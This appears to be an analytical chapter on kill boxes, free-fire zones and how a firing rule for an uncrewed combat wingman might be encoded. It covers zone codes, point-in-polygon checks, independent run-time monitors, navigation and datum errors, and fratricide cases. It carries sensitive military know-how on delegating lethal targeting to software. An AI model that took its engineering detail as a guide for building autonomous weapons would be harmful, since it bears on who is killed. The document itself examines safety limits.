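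### What the box removes and what it leaves to the crew

Suppose a pilot sees a line of trucks on a road, short of the fire support coordination line and outside any kill box. Before attacking, the pilot needs near-real-time approval from the ground commander, even if the mission was planned the day before. The request reaches someone who knows where the friendly patrols are and whether the army wants the road intact for its own advance.

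A pilot does not have to call for clearance before attacking trucks in an open kill box. For the whole area, the commander has already kept friendly troops out, separated the artillery from the aircraft and decided that attacks suit the plan. The box removes no other requirement.

The pilot still has to establish that the trucks belong to the enemy, look for civilians, estimate how many an attack would harm and judge whether that harm would be excessive for what the attack would achieve. The rules of engagement and any no-fire areas apply in full. Interdiction crews often attack targets that were unknown when the mission was planned, and they may have only minutes, whereas deliberate planning takes hours or days. Even at that pace, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive identification and validation of the target. They add that in some cases a single aircrew could perform every step and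 hold the authority to engage.

The judgment about the target therefore shifts to the crew in the cockpit. In the ordinary procedure, the ground commander's staff might have caught the pilot's mistake during the call by pointing out that a relief convoy was due on that road. With the box open, they no longer have that chance, so the crew's own check matters more.

### Free-fire areas and the free-fire zones of Vietnam

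American doctrine has another permissive measure, the free-fire area, that resembles a kill box. Any weapon system may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that established it, usually a division or higher. Commanders also use these areas for aircraft to drop unwanted bombs before landing. A free-fire area does not include airspace, and the U.S. Army advises commanders to consider adding some where aircraft drop unwanted bombs into an area that artillery is also shelling. A kill box includes the air above it, is mainly for aircraft, and keeps out friendly troops and aircraft that are not taking part. Crews and gunners using either measure must still obey the rules of engagement and the law of war.

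The free-fire zones of the Vietnam War had nearly the same name as the modern free-fire area and began from the same idea. South Vietnamese officials, typically the province chief, agreed that an area held no friendly forces or population, and American and South Vietnamese units could then bomb or shell it without clearing each attack. Many villagers had received leaflets telling them to leave, or troops had moved them out. Some stayed, and others returned to their fields. Many soldiers treated a person's presence in the zone as proof that the person was an enemy. The term gained such a bad reputation that the American command replaced it with "specified strike zone".

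Formally, the province chief had answered a question about who else was in the area, but soldiers used his answer to decide whether each person there was a civilian. His answer could not settle that, since a civilian who ignores a warning to leave is still a civilian. A kill box does not justify this inference either. Software could unintentionally reintroduce it, for instance if programmers set a lower threshold for classifying a vehicle as hostile inside a box than outside one.

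### Chamayou's criticism

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou devoted a chapter to the kill box in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013 in French, 2015 in English). He describes it as a temporary zone of killing that commanders can switch on and off. In his account, the old battlefield was a continuous territory with a front, and the kill box replaces it with a set of cubes, each active during its own hours. The cubes have no fixed size, so one could shrink to a house, a room or the space around one person's body. If a force can open a small enough cube wherever a wanted person turns up, the battlefield can follow that person anywhere in the world. Chamayou thinks the claim of precision contributes to this, because a strike that affects so little ground is easier to defend in a country where there is no war.

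The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that designating a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". A commander who opens one waives the requirement to call before firing, but the law and the rules of engagement still apply. The doctrine also ties each box to a commander with an assigned area of operations, who must consult neighbouring units and publish the box to everyone it affects. Opening a kill box does not provide the legal and political approval needed to strike a wanted person far from any front.

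The reply reads the documents correctly, and Chamayou's picture of free killing inside the cube does not match them. The reply is less reassuring about what happens in the field. Vietnam's free-fire zones also rested on a waiver of coordination, but soldiers treated them as more than that. The 2019 wording could also be firmer. It states that attacks in a kill box "should comply" with the rules of engagement and the law of war, while the line on free-fire areas states that they "still comply". The legal duty is the same either way, but a critic could fairly ask why the weaker wording was kept.

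Chamayou's argument about geography is harder to answer from a fire support manual because it concerns where governments choose to fight. A government could kill someone in a distant country without drawing a kill box.

The reply also depends entirely on the crew in the aircraft, who keep attacks in a kill box from being indiscriminate by identifying each target before they fire. If their judgment were removed and nothing as good replaced it, the box would become much more like what Chamayou described.

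### Why the box does not carry over to air combat

A kill box covers attacks on surface targets, so it does not permit an uncrewed wingman to fight other aircraft, which is the wingman's main job. The usual air defence rules still govern any shot at an aircraft inside the box. For example, an uncrewed wingman that had just attacked trucks in a blue box could not use the box as authority to shoot at a helicopter overhead.

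A commander could try to create an aerial equivalent of the kill box by setting a floor, a ceiling and hours for a block of airspace and announcing that friendly aircraft had left it. Some of the method would transfer, since existing kill boxes already keep out aircraft that are not taking part. The box would also help an aircraft cut off by jamming, because it could engage targets inside the box without calling anyone to coordinate.

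A block of airspace is harder to keep clear than a box on the ground. On the ground, one headquarters commands nearly all the friendly troops who could be in the box, and those troops move slowly. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour needs almost an hour to cross a full cell from south to north, while a jet at 300 metres a second needs about three minutes. The friendly aircraft that might cross the block may belong to several services or allied countries, and airliners answer to no military headquarters. To keep the block empty, an air commander must continuously watch it and turn traffic away. The wingman would have to be told whether the block was still clear, and the jamming that made the block useful would stop it from receiving that information.

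Air targets also differ from ground targets. Interdiction crews look for targets such as tank columns, fuel dumps and artillery, many of which stay in place long enough for a second look. A pilot can tell much less from a long-range radar contact than from a truck seen through a targeting camera. For these reasons, a safe aerial box would probably be small, short-lived and close to an area covered by friendly radar, or else lie over territory where no friendly or civilian aircraft should be flying. A commander might still find it useful for a planned half-hour raid.

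### The crew as second judge

A shot in a kill box depends on two human judgments. The commander who opens the box judges that friendly forces are out of the area, that the enemy is probably in it, and that attacks there serve the plan. The crew later judges the specific target. Neither judgment can replace the other, because the commander has not seen the target and the crew does not know the whole plan. Whether the commander's judgment alone could be enough for a shot is a separate question, which arises only when no crew judges the target.

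A person can still judge each target when no one is aboard the aircraft. Fillman and DeFore note that crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone flown from the ground, can use kill boxes for interdiction. These crews study the target on a screen and decide whether to attack it. An uncrewed wingman could work the same way, with an operator approving each target while the kill box provided coordination with ground forces. That would fit the Air Force's current rule. Under full delegation, the commander would still judge the area, but software would judge the target.

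Crews can misjudge targets. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft repeatedly bombed vehicles carrying refugees near the town of Djakovica because the pilots took the vehicles to be military. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal put the dead at 70 to 75. It observed that a crew flying fast and high has trouble telling military from civilian vehicles in a convoy, and that in most of the attacking jets one person had to both fly and identify targets. It also found that the attack stopped once the crews realized civilians were present.

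The incident supports both sides of the argument over delegation. Software with a good camera and a well-tested classifier might have recognised the tractors sooner than the pilots, who also had to fly their aircraft. But the pilots stopped when they learned that the basis for their attack was wrong, and nobody had specified in advance the kind of information that changed their minds. Software can act on such information only if its designers foresaw it, or if it is general enough to recognise that a fact matters without having been told to look for it.

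The proportion of a classifier's targets that are civilian depends on the mix of vehicles in the kill box. Suppose the software labels 95 per cent of military trucks as military, and wrongly does the same to 5 per cent of civilian ones. When the commander opens the box, nine out of ten trucks on the road are military. Of every 1,000 trucks, the software flags 855 military and 5 civilian ones, so more than 99 per cent of its targets are correct. By the afternoon the army has withdrawn and people are fleeing along the same road, so only one truck in ten is military. Of every 1,000 trucks, the software now flags 95 military and 45 civilian ones. Nearly a third of its targets are civilian, although its error rates have not changed and the box is still open.

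A human crew with the same error rates would do just as badly if it looked at each truck in isolation. But crews usually also notice that the traffic is now heading the other way, that there are mattresses on the roofs and that nobody is keeping military spacing, and they may come to doubt that any given truck is military. Programmers could build some of this judgement into software by having it stop firing when the mix of traffic changes or when it finds far more targets than the commander expected. A commander could also restrict the software to objects that civilians do not own, such as air defence radars that are transmitting, for which the mix of traffic hardly matters.

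## Turning a zone into a firing rule

Software can apply a zone only if the zone is expressed as numbers it can compare with other numbers. An airspace control order already contains most of them. Army Study Guide, a training website for soldiers, reproduces a form with separate lines for the action (establish or cancel), the shape of the area (boundary or circle), its coordinates, its width or radius, and its lower and upper altitudes to the nearest 100 feet. With start and stop times added, a square fighter engagement zone measuring 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) on each side can be described by four corners, two altitudes, two times and a code for the type of zone.

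Most of a zone's meaning is in its code. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes* lists 109 codes, including JEZ for a joint engagement zone, LMEZ for a missile engagement zone on land and WFZ for a weapons free zone. A fighter engagement zone must be entered as LFEZ, because the military's message format does not include FEZ, the abbreviation that doctrine uses. NIEM, a data vocabulary that American government agencies share, publishes the codes in XML, a text format that computers can check automatically, so a program can reject any code not on the list.

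A program can misread even a valid code. Officers writing for the Air Land Sea Application Center found more than 160 usages when they combined American and NATO doctrine with a proposed airspace planning tool. They also found that joint publications were inconsistent about which measures apply to airspace and which coordinate fire. The free-fire area, for example, is listed among the airspace codes as FFA although it contains no airspace, so a program that treated every entry as a volume of airspace would look for a floor and ceiling that do not exist. No code gives permission to fire, so someone must separately specify what an uncrewed wingman may do when it receives LFEZ.

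The order must then reach the aircraft in a format it can read. Fillman and DeFore explain that the freeze that kept kill boxes out of the airspace order for years also had a benefit, because everyone's software went on reading the same 2004 message format while other military software changed quickly. Uncrewed aircraft will probably use newer formats. In January the U.S. Air Force released version 2.5 of its *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), which defines messages that machines can exchange across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. A zone drawn in the old format would have to be converted for an aircraft that used the new one. Fillman and DeFore warn that "any assumed, and not tested, digital linkage represents risk". A simple test would be to send a few hundred zones through the whole chain and compare the corners, altitudes and times that came out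 with those that went in.

### Inside or outside

Checking altitude and time takes two comparisons each. A target at 31,000 feet at 11:20 is within the limits of a zone that runs from 20,000 to 45,000 feet and from 10:00 to 12:00. Checking the target's position against the zone's corners takes more work, because a zone may follow a river or bend around a neighbour's airspace.

Programs usually use ray casting to check whether a target is inside a zone. The program draws an imaginary line from the target in one direction, say due east, and counts the sides of the zone that the line crosses. The target is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, including zero. For each side, the program first checks whether one end lies north of the target and the other does not. If so, it calculates the side's east-west position level with the target, and counts a crossing if that point is east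 of the target. Suppose the target is at (10, 12) on a flat grid marked in nautical miles, and one side runs from (28, 0) to (34, 30). The side is level with the target two-fifths of the way along, where its east-west position is 28 + 0.4 × 6 = 30.4. That is east of the target, so the crossing counts.

The first check handles a line that passes exactly through a corner. Without it, a program would count the corner twice, once for each side that meets there, and could treat a target in the middle of the zone as outside it.

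*Specification and Evaluation of Geofence Boundary Violation Detection Algorithms*, by Stevens, Rastgoftar and Atkins, compares ray casting with a method that cuts the zone into triangles beforehand and checks each one for the target. Another, the winding-number method, adds up the angle through which an observer at the target would turn while watching someone walk once around the boundary. The total is a full circle if the target is inside the zone and zero if it is outside.

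All of these methods are correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues warn that straightforward code for these methods can give incorrect results. Most rounding errors affect only points very close to the boundary, where the uncertainty in the target's measured position is far larger. The more serious errors occur when rounding makes a program miss or double-count a crossing near a corner, which can reverse the answer for a target miles from any edge. Moscato and colleagues therefore produced a version of the winding-number method with a machine-checked proof. It returns a warning when rounding might have changed the answer, and a weapon could treat that warning as a refusal of permission to fire.

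Even a correct method for testing whether a target is inside a zone can give wrong answers if the zone was entered wrongly. If a clerk enters the corners of a square in the wrong order, two sides cross and the zone becomes an hourglass with half the area. A program will test targets against that shape without reporting an error. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA device that keeps small drones inside or outside chosen areas. The device accepts a zone of any shape as long as the sides join up and do not cross. A weapon's software should make the same check before a zone takes effect.

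Missing input is more dangerous because many programs mark a missing number with a special value, and any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. Suppose a programmer writes the altitude condition as "block the shot if the target is below the floor or above the ceiling". If the radar supplies no altitude, both tests are false, so the program treats the target as inside the zone and doesn't block the shot. The condition "allow the shot only if the target is at or above the floor and at or below the ceiling" would block it, because those tests are also false.

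Positions also arrive at intervals, so a program that checks only the latest one can miss an aircraft that cut briefly across a corner between readings. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a monitor that tests whether the aircraft's line of flight meets a side of the zone, measures the distance to each side, and estimates the time until the aircraft will cross. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) gives the code for a similar four-cornered zone, with one threshold for distance to the edge and another for time. These monitors are meant to keep a drone inside its own permitted area. Applied to an enemy aircraft, the same calculation estimates how long a missile has before its target leaves the zone.

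### Which position has to be inside

Suppose an enemy aircraft is inside the zone, 5 nautical miles from its eastern edge, and flying straight out at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A missile launched now from the uncrewed wingman would need 60 seconds to reach it. The enemy crosses the edge after 37.5 seconds, and the missile reaches it 3 nautical miles outside, perhaps in airspace assigned to a missile battery or belonging to a neutral country.

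A rule that checks the target's position only at launch allows this shot, but one that checks the predicted intercept point, where missile and target should meet, blocks it. The wingman could still chase the enemy until a missile would reach it before it left the zone, or hand the target to someone else.

Testing only the intercept point fails in the opposite case. If the enemy were 5 nautical miles outside the edge and flying in, the missile would meet it 3 nautical miles inside, but at launch the enemy would still be in someone else's airspace and might never enter the zone. Requiring both the enemy's position at launch and the intercept point to be inside the zone handles both cases, but the wingman would have to hold its fire for 37.5 seconds while an enemy flew towards it.

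The double test still relies on a prediction, usually that the target will hold its course and speed. An enemy flying parallel to the edge, 5 nautical miles inside it, passes both tests, but its pilot may be warned of the missile, turn hard for the edge and be outside before the missile arrives. To rule that out, the commander would have to allow shots only at targets at least 8 nautical miles from every side. In a zone 30 nautical miles square, that leaves a core of 14 by 14, or 196 of its 900 square nautical miles. A zone 16 nautical miles across would have no core. A commander could reasonably demand the full margin only on sides that border friendly or neutral airspace, and accept that an enemy may be hit a few miles beyond a side that faces enemy territory.

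The wingman's own position is the easiest to measure but the least informative about the shot, because an AIM-120 fired from the middle of that same zone can reach targets beyond every side. Testing the wingman's position is still worthwhile, since a wingman that has strayed into the next zone may be in a missile crew's line of fire, but it cannot replace a test on the target.

A missile can also leave the zone when the wingman and its target are both inside it. If the zone has a notch cut out of it, the straight line between them may cross the notch. Long-range missiles often climb well above both aircraft, where thinner air slows them less, and may pass through the zone's ceiling. An AIM-120 uses its own radar to find its target in the last part of its flight, so if the target has escaped, the missile may find another aircraft nearby. A missile that hits nothing flies on until it runs out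 of speed or destroys itself.

Naval forces already block out airspace beyond a missile's target. The code list includes the missile arc, a wedge normally 10 degrees wide, centred on the target's bearing and extending to the missile's maximum range. For a missile that can fly 40 nautical miles, the arc is 7 nautical miles wide at the far end and covers about 140 square nautical miles, even if the target is only 10 miles from the ship. Similarly, Young and colleagues recommend in their criteria for small drones that designers allow for fast-moving parts that a damaged aircraft might throw beyond the boundary.

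A missile's 40-mile arc will not fit inside a 30-mile zone, so requiring the whole path to stay inside would forbid most long-range shots. Two nested areas would work better. Targets would have to be in the inner area both at launch and at the predicted intercept. The outer area would cover everywhere a missile fired at those targets could reach, and friendly and civilian traffic would stay out of it. The software would also check each arc against no-fire areas and known friendly aircraft. Clearing the outer area beforehand would matter most when the wingman's link was jammed, because it would then have data only on the friendly aircraft its own sensors could detect.

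### The rule as a list of conditions

Place is one condition in a firing rule, the full set of conditions that software must find true before it releases a weapon without asking a person. A minimal rule has five:

Fire only if PLACE and TIME and TARGET and SHOTS and NO RECALL.

A list of conditions joined by "and", which logicians call a conjunction, is false if any one of them is false. The table applies the rule to the departing enemy, assuming that the time is 11:30, the zone closes at 12:00, and the commander has allowed two shots.

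| Condition | What the software tests | Departing enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Place at launch | Target inside the corners and between floor and ceiling | True: 5 nautical miles inside |
| Place at intercept | Predicted meeting point inside the same limits | False: 3 nautical miles outside |
| Time | Launch after the start, intercept before the stop | True: 29 minutes to spare |
| Target | Track matches the description the commander gave | True |
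| Shots | Fewer launches so far than the limit | True: none of two |
| No recall | No order received to stop | True |

The software would hold fire because of the second line. The time condition has a similar problem. If the authority ends at 12:00:00, a missile launched at 11:59:30 with a 60-second flight arrives half a minute too late, so the test should add the flight time to the current time before comparing it with the stop time.

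The rule must include place and time because the commander's authority does not exist outside them. They also limit how much harm an imperfect target test can do. Suppose 400 friendly and civilian aircraft cross the theatre in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 200 of them to its target description. Authority to fire everywhere, all day, would produce about two wrong shots. If only ten of those aircraft pass through the zone during its two open hours, the expected number falls to 0.05, or roughly one chance in twenty of a wrong shot, even though the software is no more accurate.

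For the same reason, place and time can never be enough to justify firing. All ten friendly and civilian aircraft satisfy both conditions, and only the target description keeps the wingman from shooting at them. That description itself requires several conditions at once, which for a cruise missile might be a speed within a set band, a height below a maximum, no friendly reply to a coded query and agreement from a second source. It also has to change with the weapons control status.

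The place condition requires the target to be inside the permitted zone and outside every no-fire area. Safeguard limits a drone's own flight in the same way, with one stay-in area per operation and as many stay-out areas as the operator wants.

The limit on shots caps the damage if the target description is badly wrong. A commander has to specify whether the limit counts missiles or targets, because pilots often fire two missiles at one aircraft. The count must also be saved through a restart, or a computer that rebooted in flight would give the wingman its full allowance again.

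The recall condition is the weakest of the five. It is true as long as the aircraft has received no recall, so an enemy can disable the recall by jamming the link. After that, only the clock and the shot limit are certain to end the aircraft's authority to fire. The Air Force's present rule would add a sixth condition, an operator's consent to the particular shot. Jamming would make that condition false, so the aircraft could not fire.

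### Ships that fire on preset limits

Navies have used rules of this kind for decades, because a low-flying missile can appear over the horizon less than a minute before it hits. An American warship's combat system can engage automatically when a track meets limits the crew set in advance. Crews call these settings doctrine, a narrower sense of the word than the one used for published manuals. One setting might cover any track within 12 nautical miles, on a bearing between 030 and 090 degrees, closing at more than 500 knots. The range and bearing limits define a wedge that moves with the ship, and the closing speed roughly describes the target.

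*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification, refers to operators entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. The Navy says that operators of Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, normally select the weapon, while the system calculates the timing and the intercept point. NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining the Navy's ships, says Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential.

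*SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives the most detailed account of how such a system decides that a track is good enough to shoot at. It describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which links an aircraft carrier's radars and short-range missiles. Radars pick up echoes from waves, birds and weather, and a system that fired on every echo would soon waste the ship's missiles. A typical tracker therefore waits for four detections in seven looks before it reports a track. That is too slow against an incoming missile, so the Ship Self-Defense System can report a track after one to three detections if accurate speed measurements support it.

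Each track then has an estimate of how often the surroundings would produce a false one, recorded as a logarithm. A score of 5 means one false track in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, and a score of 6 means one in 114 years. If a track meets the automatic self-defence criteria and its quality is high enough, the system engages it. If the quality is too low, it waits for the next detection and recalculates. Thomas and colleagues write that the average time between false engagements has to be "many, many years".

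That figure covers only false tracks, meaning tracks with no real object behind them. It does not cover the risk of firing on a friendly jet that flies into the wedge at high speed, because the jet's track is real. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was tracking a real aircraft but had misidentified it.

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific about 2,400 kilometres west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for its Phalanx, an automatic gun for close defence. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of its engagement envelope. The aircraft was within the gun's limits on place and time, and the gun had no condition that could distinguish it from the target.

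The written rule for a maritime missile engagement zone comes closer to a firing rule for an uncrewed wingman. According to the code list, ships under "weapons free" are "automatically cleared to fire at any target which penetrates the zone", unless the target is known to be friendly, the target keeps to the airspace procedures, or the air defence commander directs otherwise. "Automatically" here means that the crew already has permission to fire, not that software does the firing. Still, that permission depends on place, weapons status, two tests of identity and the absence of a contrary order from the commander. The definition sets no limit on the number of shots and no end time.

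Ships can use loose target descriptions because they fire automatically to defend themselves, over water, at something already coming towards them, and the crew can switch the mode off. A wingman on patrol would look for targets over a much larger area that friendly aircraft also use, so the same limits of range, bearing and speed would cover far more aircraft that nobody wanted to shoot. The ships' example most strongly supports the modest delegation suggested earlier, in which the wingman may fire on its own only at cruise missiles and drones.

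### A checker apart from the autonomy software

The autonomy software that searches for targets and flies the attack is complicated, partly learned from data, and due for frequent updates. The U.S. Air Force has designed its programme around those updates. Its *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) splits the software into flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions and comes from the aircraft maker, and mission autonomy, which handles tactics and comes from a separate vendor. The service published the standard for connecting the two on 28 July 2026 (Smith, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, 2026). A YFQ-44A has already switched from one company's mission software to another's during a flight.

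If the firing rule existed only inside the mission software, any update or change of vendor could alter it, and a test of one version would show little about the next. The alternative is to put the rule in a small separate program, a checker, that stays the same while the mission software changes. The mission software would request a launch, and the checker, which could never start one itself, would test the conditions independently and either release the weapon or refuse.

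Engineers call this kind of arrangement run time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as a transparent monitor over a controller too complex to verify, and as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The controller can also be a human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which contains no machine learning, monitors a pilot and takes over the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a monitor that is completely independent of the neural network it checks, so that the network can pursue the mission while the monitor handles only safety.

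A checker on a weapon has a simpler task than one on an aircraft's controls. The collision system has to calculate a recovery manoeuvre and start it in time, whereas a firing checker can always withhold the weapon at once, without a complex calculation. Withholding the weapon may, however, leave an F-22 without help when it needs it.

NASA's Safeguard monitor runs separately from the drone's autopilot and has its own position sources. The tests used a network of small ground transmitters as well as GPS, so that losing satellite signals would not leave both the monitor and the autopilot without a position. Safeguard keeps two buffers around each boundary, and both grow with the drone's speed. Crossing the first sends a warning to the autopilot. Crossing the second triggers a separate mechanism that can cut power to the motors or open a parachute, on the assumption that the autopilot has failed.

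A firing checker could copy much of this with its own clock, receiver for recall orders, count of missiles gone from the racks and fix on the wingman's position. But the target's position would normally come from the wingman's radar or from another aircraft over a data link, the same sources the mission software uses, so an error there would cause the same mistake in both programs. Identifying the target independently would take a second set of sensors and a second classifier, which would make the checker nearly as complicated as the software it checks. The checker would therefore be strongest on time, shots and recall, weaker on place, and weakest on the target description, the one condition that separates enemies from everyone else in the zone.

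The same simplicity makes a checker testable. Young and colleagues verified Safeguard's boundary algorithms with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found awkward shapes that ordinary testing might have missed. They also ran many randomised simulations. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2017), in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, check that the code that runs on an aircraft behaves like the proven algorithm. NASA has released polygon software of this kind, *PolyCARP*, as open source with its formal models.

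Young and colleagues flew a drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangular area, and Safeguard produced no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, a drone approached a forbidden road junction at 8 metres a second, and Safeguard's warning sent it back three times. They then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the junction. The tests used small aircraft at low speed on a NASA campus, and the device still needed tougher hardware and better allowance for wind.

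Flight tests alone could never prove the kind of reliability the Navy asks of its ships. To be 95 per cent confident that a system averages no more than one false engagement per 100,000 hours, testers would need to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation, without a false engagement. Proofs can provide most of the missing evidence for the clock, the counter and the polygon test, because the right answer for each is exactly defined. "Enemy aircraft" has no such definition, so testers have to rely on samples to check the target description, and those samples are useful only to the extent that they resemble the aircraft the wingman will meet.

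A proof also depends on the data the checker receives. Young and colleagues consider the polygons the part of the preloaded data most vulnerable to error, and apply to them the standards that commercial aviation uses for navigation data. Those standards require evidence that the data are accurate and complete, a record of every change back to the originator, and confidence that the data apply to the period in which they will be used. An expired zone from yesterday's order would fail the last requirement even if its boundaries were accurate to the metre.

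## Errors at the edge of a zone

A checker that calculates correctly can still allow a shot the commander never meant to permit, because the positions and coordinates it uses may be wrong. A boundary error is any mismatch between the zone the commander meant and the zone, or the position in it, on which the weapon acts. Such errors have four sources: the aircraft's estimate of its own position may be wrong, its estimate of the target's position may be wrong, it may hold an old version of the zone or the wrong coordinates for it, or the people who drew the zone may have been wrong about who was where. A margin inside the boundary can absorb a position error of a mile or two, but it does not protect friendly troops in an area the commander believes is empty.

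### The aircraft's own position

While satellite navigation works, an aircraft usually knows its position to within a few metres, which hardly matters in a zone 30 nautical miles across. But an enemy who jams the radio link will probably jam the satellite signals too. The aircraft then has to rely on inertial navigation, which *Introduction to Inertial Navigation* describes as measuring a craft's movement from a known starting point by sensing its accelerations. The gyroscopes and accelerometers need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them. But they make tiny errors, and because the navigation computer keeps adding up their measurements, the estimated position drifts from the true one.

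Inertial navigation systems of the class airliners carry typically drift by about one nautical mile an hour, according to the textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology*. Engineers often express navigation accuracy as circular error probable, the radius of a circle that contains the true position with a stated probability. If a manufacturer states no probability, the textbook advises assuming 50 per cent. On that basis, after an hour without satellite navigation, the aircraft will be more than a nautical mile off on about half its flights. The drift starts from the last good fix, so an aircraft that can check its position against a landmark on its radar can reset the error to nearly zero.

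Software can allow for a worsening position fix if it receives estimates of the fix's accuracy. The geofence code in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* takes in the satellite receiver's estimates of its horizontal and vertical accuracy along with the position. A firing checker could use the same estimates to shrink the zone as accuracy falls. This works against jamming but not against spoofing, in which an enemy broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, because a spoofed receiver may report a wrong position with excellent accuracy. Comparing that position with the inertial system's would expose a sudden jump of several miles, but a gradual shift of half a mile would look like ordinary drift.

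*Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a 1991 case in which ground troops were wrong about their own position. Soldiers of an armoured cavalry regiment did not establish where they were and crossed a boundary between two corps, beyond which they knew there might be friendly forces. They fired on what they took to be enemy troops around some buildings, killing one American soldier and wounding another. Their rules of engagement forbade them to fire below the boundary, or at all unless someone fired on them first. The boundary rule was clear, but it could not prevent the shooting because the soldiers did not know which side of the line they were on.

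### The target's position

An uncrewed wingman's radar measures a target's distance and direction from the wingman. Distance is easier to measure, because the radar only has to time an echo. An error in direction puts the target's plotted position off by an amount that grows with range. A half-degree error shifts the position by 0.17 nautical miles at a range of 20 miles, 0.35 at 40 miles and 0.7 at 80 miles.

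To place the target on the map, the software adds this measurement to the wingman's own estimated position, so any drift in that estimate shifts the target by the same amount. If an airliner is flying 0.3 nautical miles outside the eastern edge of a zone and the wingman's inertial system has drifted 0.6 miles west, the software will plot the airliner 0.3 miles inside the zone, even when the radar measurement is exact.

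A wingman could avoid its own radar's errors by taking the target's position from another aircraft over a data link, but that position would include the other aircraft's errors and arrive late. A jet flying at 300 metres a second moves 1.5 kilometres, or 0.8 nautical miles, in five seconds. A five-second-old track therefore has a larger position error than one with a half-degree bearing error at 40 miles, unless the software corrects for the delay by moving the target forward along its last known course.

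A missile may also hit somewhere other than the target position stored in the computer. A U.S. Marine Corps account of the 1991 Gulf War describes an American A-10 attack jet that fired a Maverick missile during a night battle near the Kuwaiti border, under the control of a Marine on the ground. The missile hit a Marine armoured vehicle about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target, killing seven Marines. Checking whether the intended target was inside a zone would not have protected the vehicle's crew.

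### The aircraft's copy of the zone

Latitude and longitude identify a point only in combination with a datum, a model of the Earth's size and shape with a fixed reference from which to measure. GPS uses the WGS 84 datum, but many older maps use others, in which the same coordinates refer to a different place on the ground. GICHD, a demining organisation in Geneva, warns in a fact sheet that choosing the wrong datum can shift a position by up to 200 or 300 metres (GICHD (2007)). Around Tokyo the difference was about 500 metres.

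The military maps of the Balkans that American forces used in the mid-1990s were on a European datum from 1950. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, their legends carried notes on how to convert positions to WGS 84. A person could read the note, but a computer would not normally act on it in a scan of the map. If a clerk copied a zone's corners from such a map into a system that used WGS 84, the whole zone would move a few hundred metres. Because all four corners would move together, the shape would still look right and pass any check for crossed sides.

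Switching to the correct datum can also cause problems. GEBCO, an international programme that maps the ocean floor, published an account of ships that arrived in Japan navigating on WGS 84 when Japanese charts used the Tokyo datum. The channel at the entrance to Tokyo Bay is 700 metres wide, so a 500-metre error was serious. Yet mariners were reluctant to switch datums on the way in, because the autopilot treated the sudden jump in position as a navigation fault and shut down. A firing checker that treated every jump as a fault would also shut down, though for a weapon that is the safer error.

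Datum errors shift a boundary by hundreds of metres, but a missed update can put it wrong by 10 miles or more if staff have moved it to make room for friendly aircraft. Fillman and DeFore put the peak rate of changes in past large wars at twelve a day, or one every two hours on average. If the changes came at regular intervals, a wingman out of contact for 45 minutes would have a 37.5 per cent chance of missing one, although most changes would concern other aircraft's airspace.

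Numbering each version of the order is a better remedy here than widening the margin, because nobody can predict how far the staff will move a line. While the link works, the checker would compare its version number with the controller's every minute or so and block firing if the two differed. Once the link fails, the commander has to decide how long to rely on the last confirmed version.

### What the geofencing proofs cover

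The most thorough public work on software that decides whether an aircraft is inside a zone comes from computer scientists at NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace. Their proofs deal with errors in the calculation, not errors in the data.

In slides hosted by Frama-C (2016), a project that makes tools for analysing programs, NASA's César Muñoz asked, "The algorithms are formally verified, but is the code correct?" Rounding can cause errors in the code because the inside-or-outside test repeatedly checks whether a number is positive or negative, for example to determine whether a corner of the zone lies east or west of the target.

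Moscato and colleagues used a technique from *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) to replace each such question with two stricter ones. Their program first calculates how large the rounding error could be. It accepts "east" only if the difference is at least that large, and "west" only if the difference is below zero by more than that amount. Otherwise, it returns its warning. For coordinates of up to 1,000 units, the calculated maximum error is less than four trillionths of a unit, which is a few millionths of a millimetre if the units are nautical miles.

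They then proved that whenever the program returns "inside" or "outside" without a warning, the exact algorithm would return the same answer. They did not prove how often the warning appears. A program that always returned a warning would also satisfy the theorem, and a weapon that used it and treated warnings as refusals would never fire, so testers would still have to count the warnings in realistic use.

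The proof also assumes that the sides of the zone do not cross and that the exact algorithm is correct. To support the second assumption, Moscato and colleagues relied on a proof that the algorithm always agrees with another accepted method. They said that proving it correct from the geometrical meaning of "inside" was a hard problem beyond the paper's scope. The guarantee applies to the program as written in C, so users still have to trust the compiler that translates it for the aircraft's processor. Most importantly for a weapon, the proof assumes that the target's coordinates are exact. If the radar has put an airliner on the wrong side of the line, the program will report it there.

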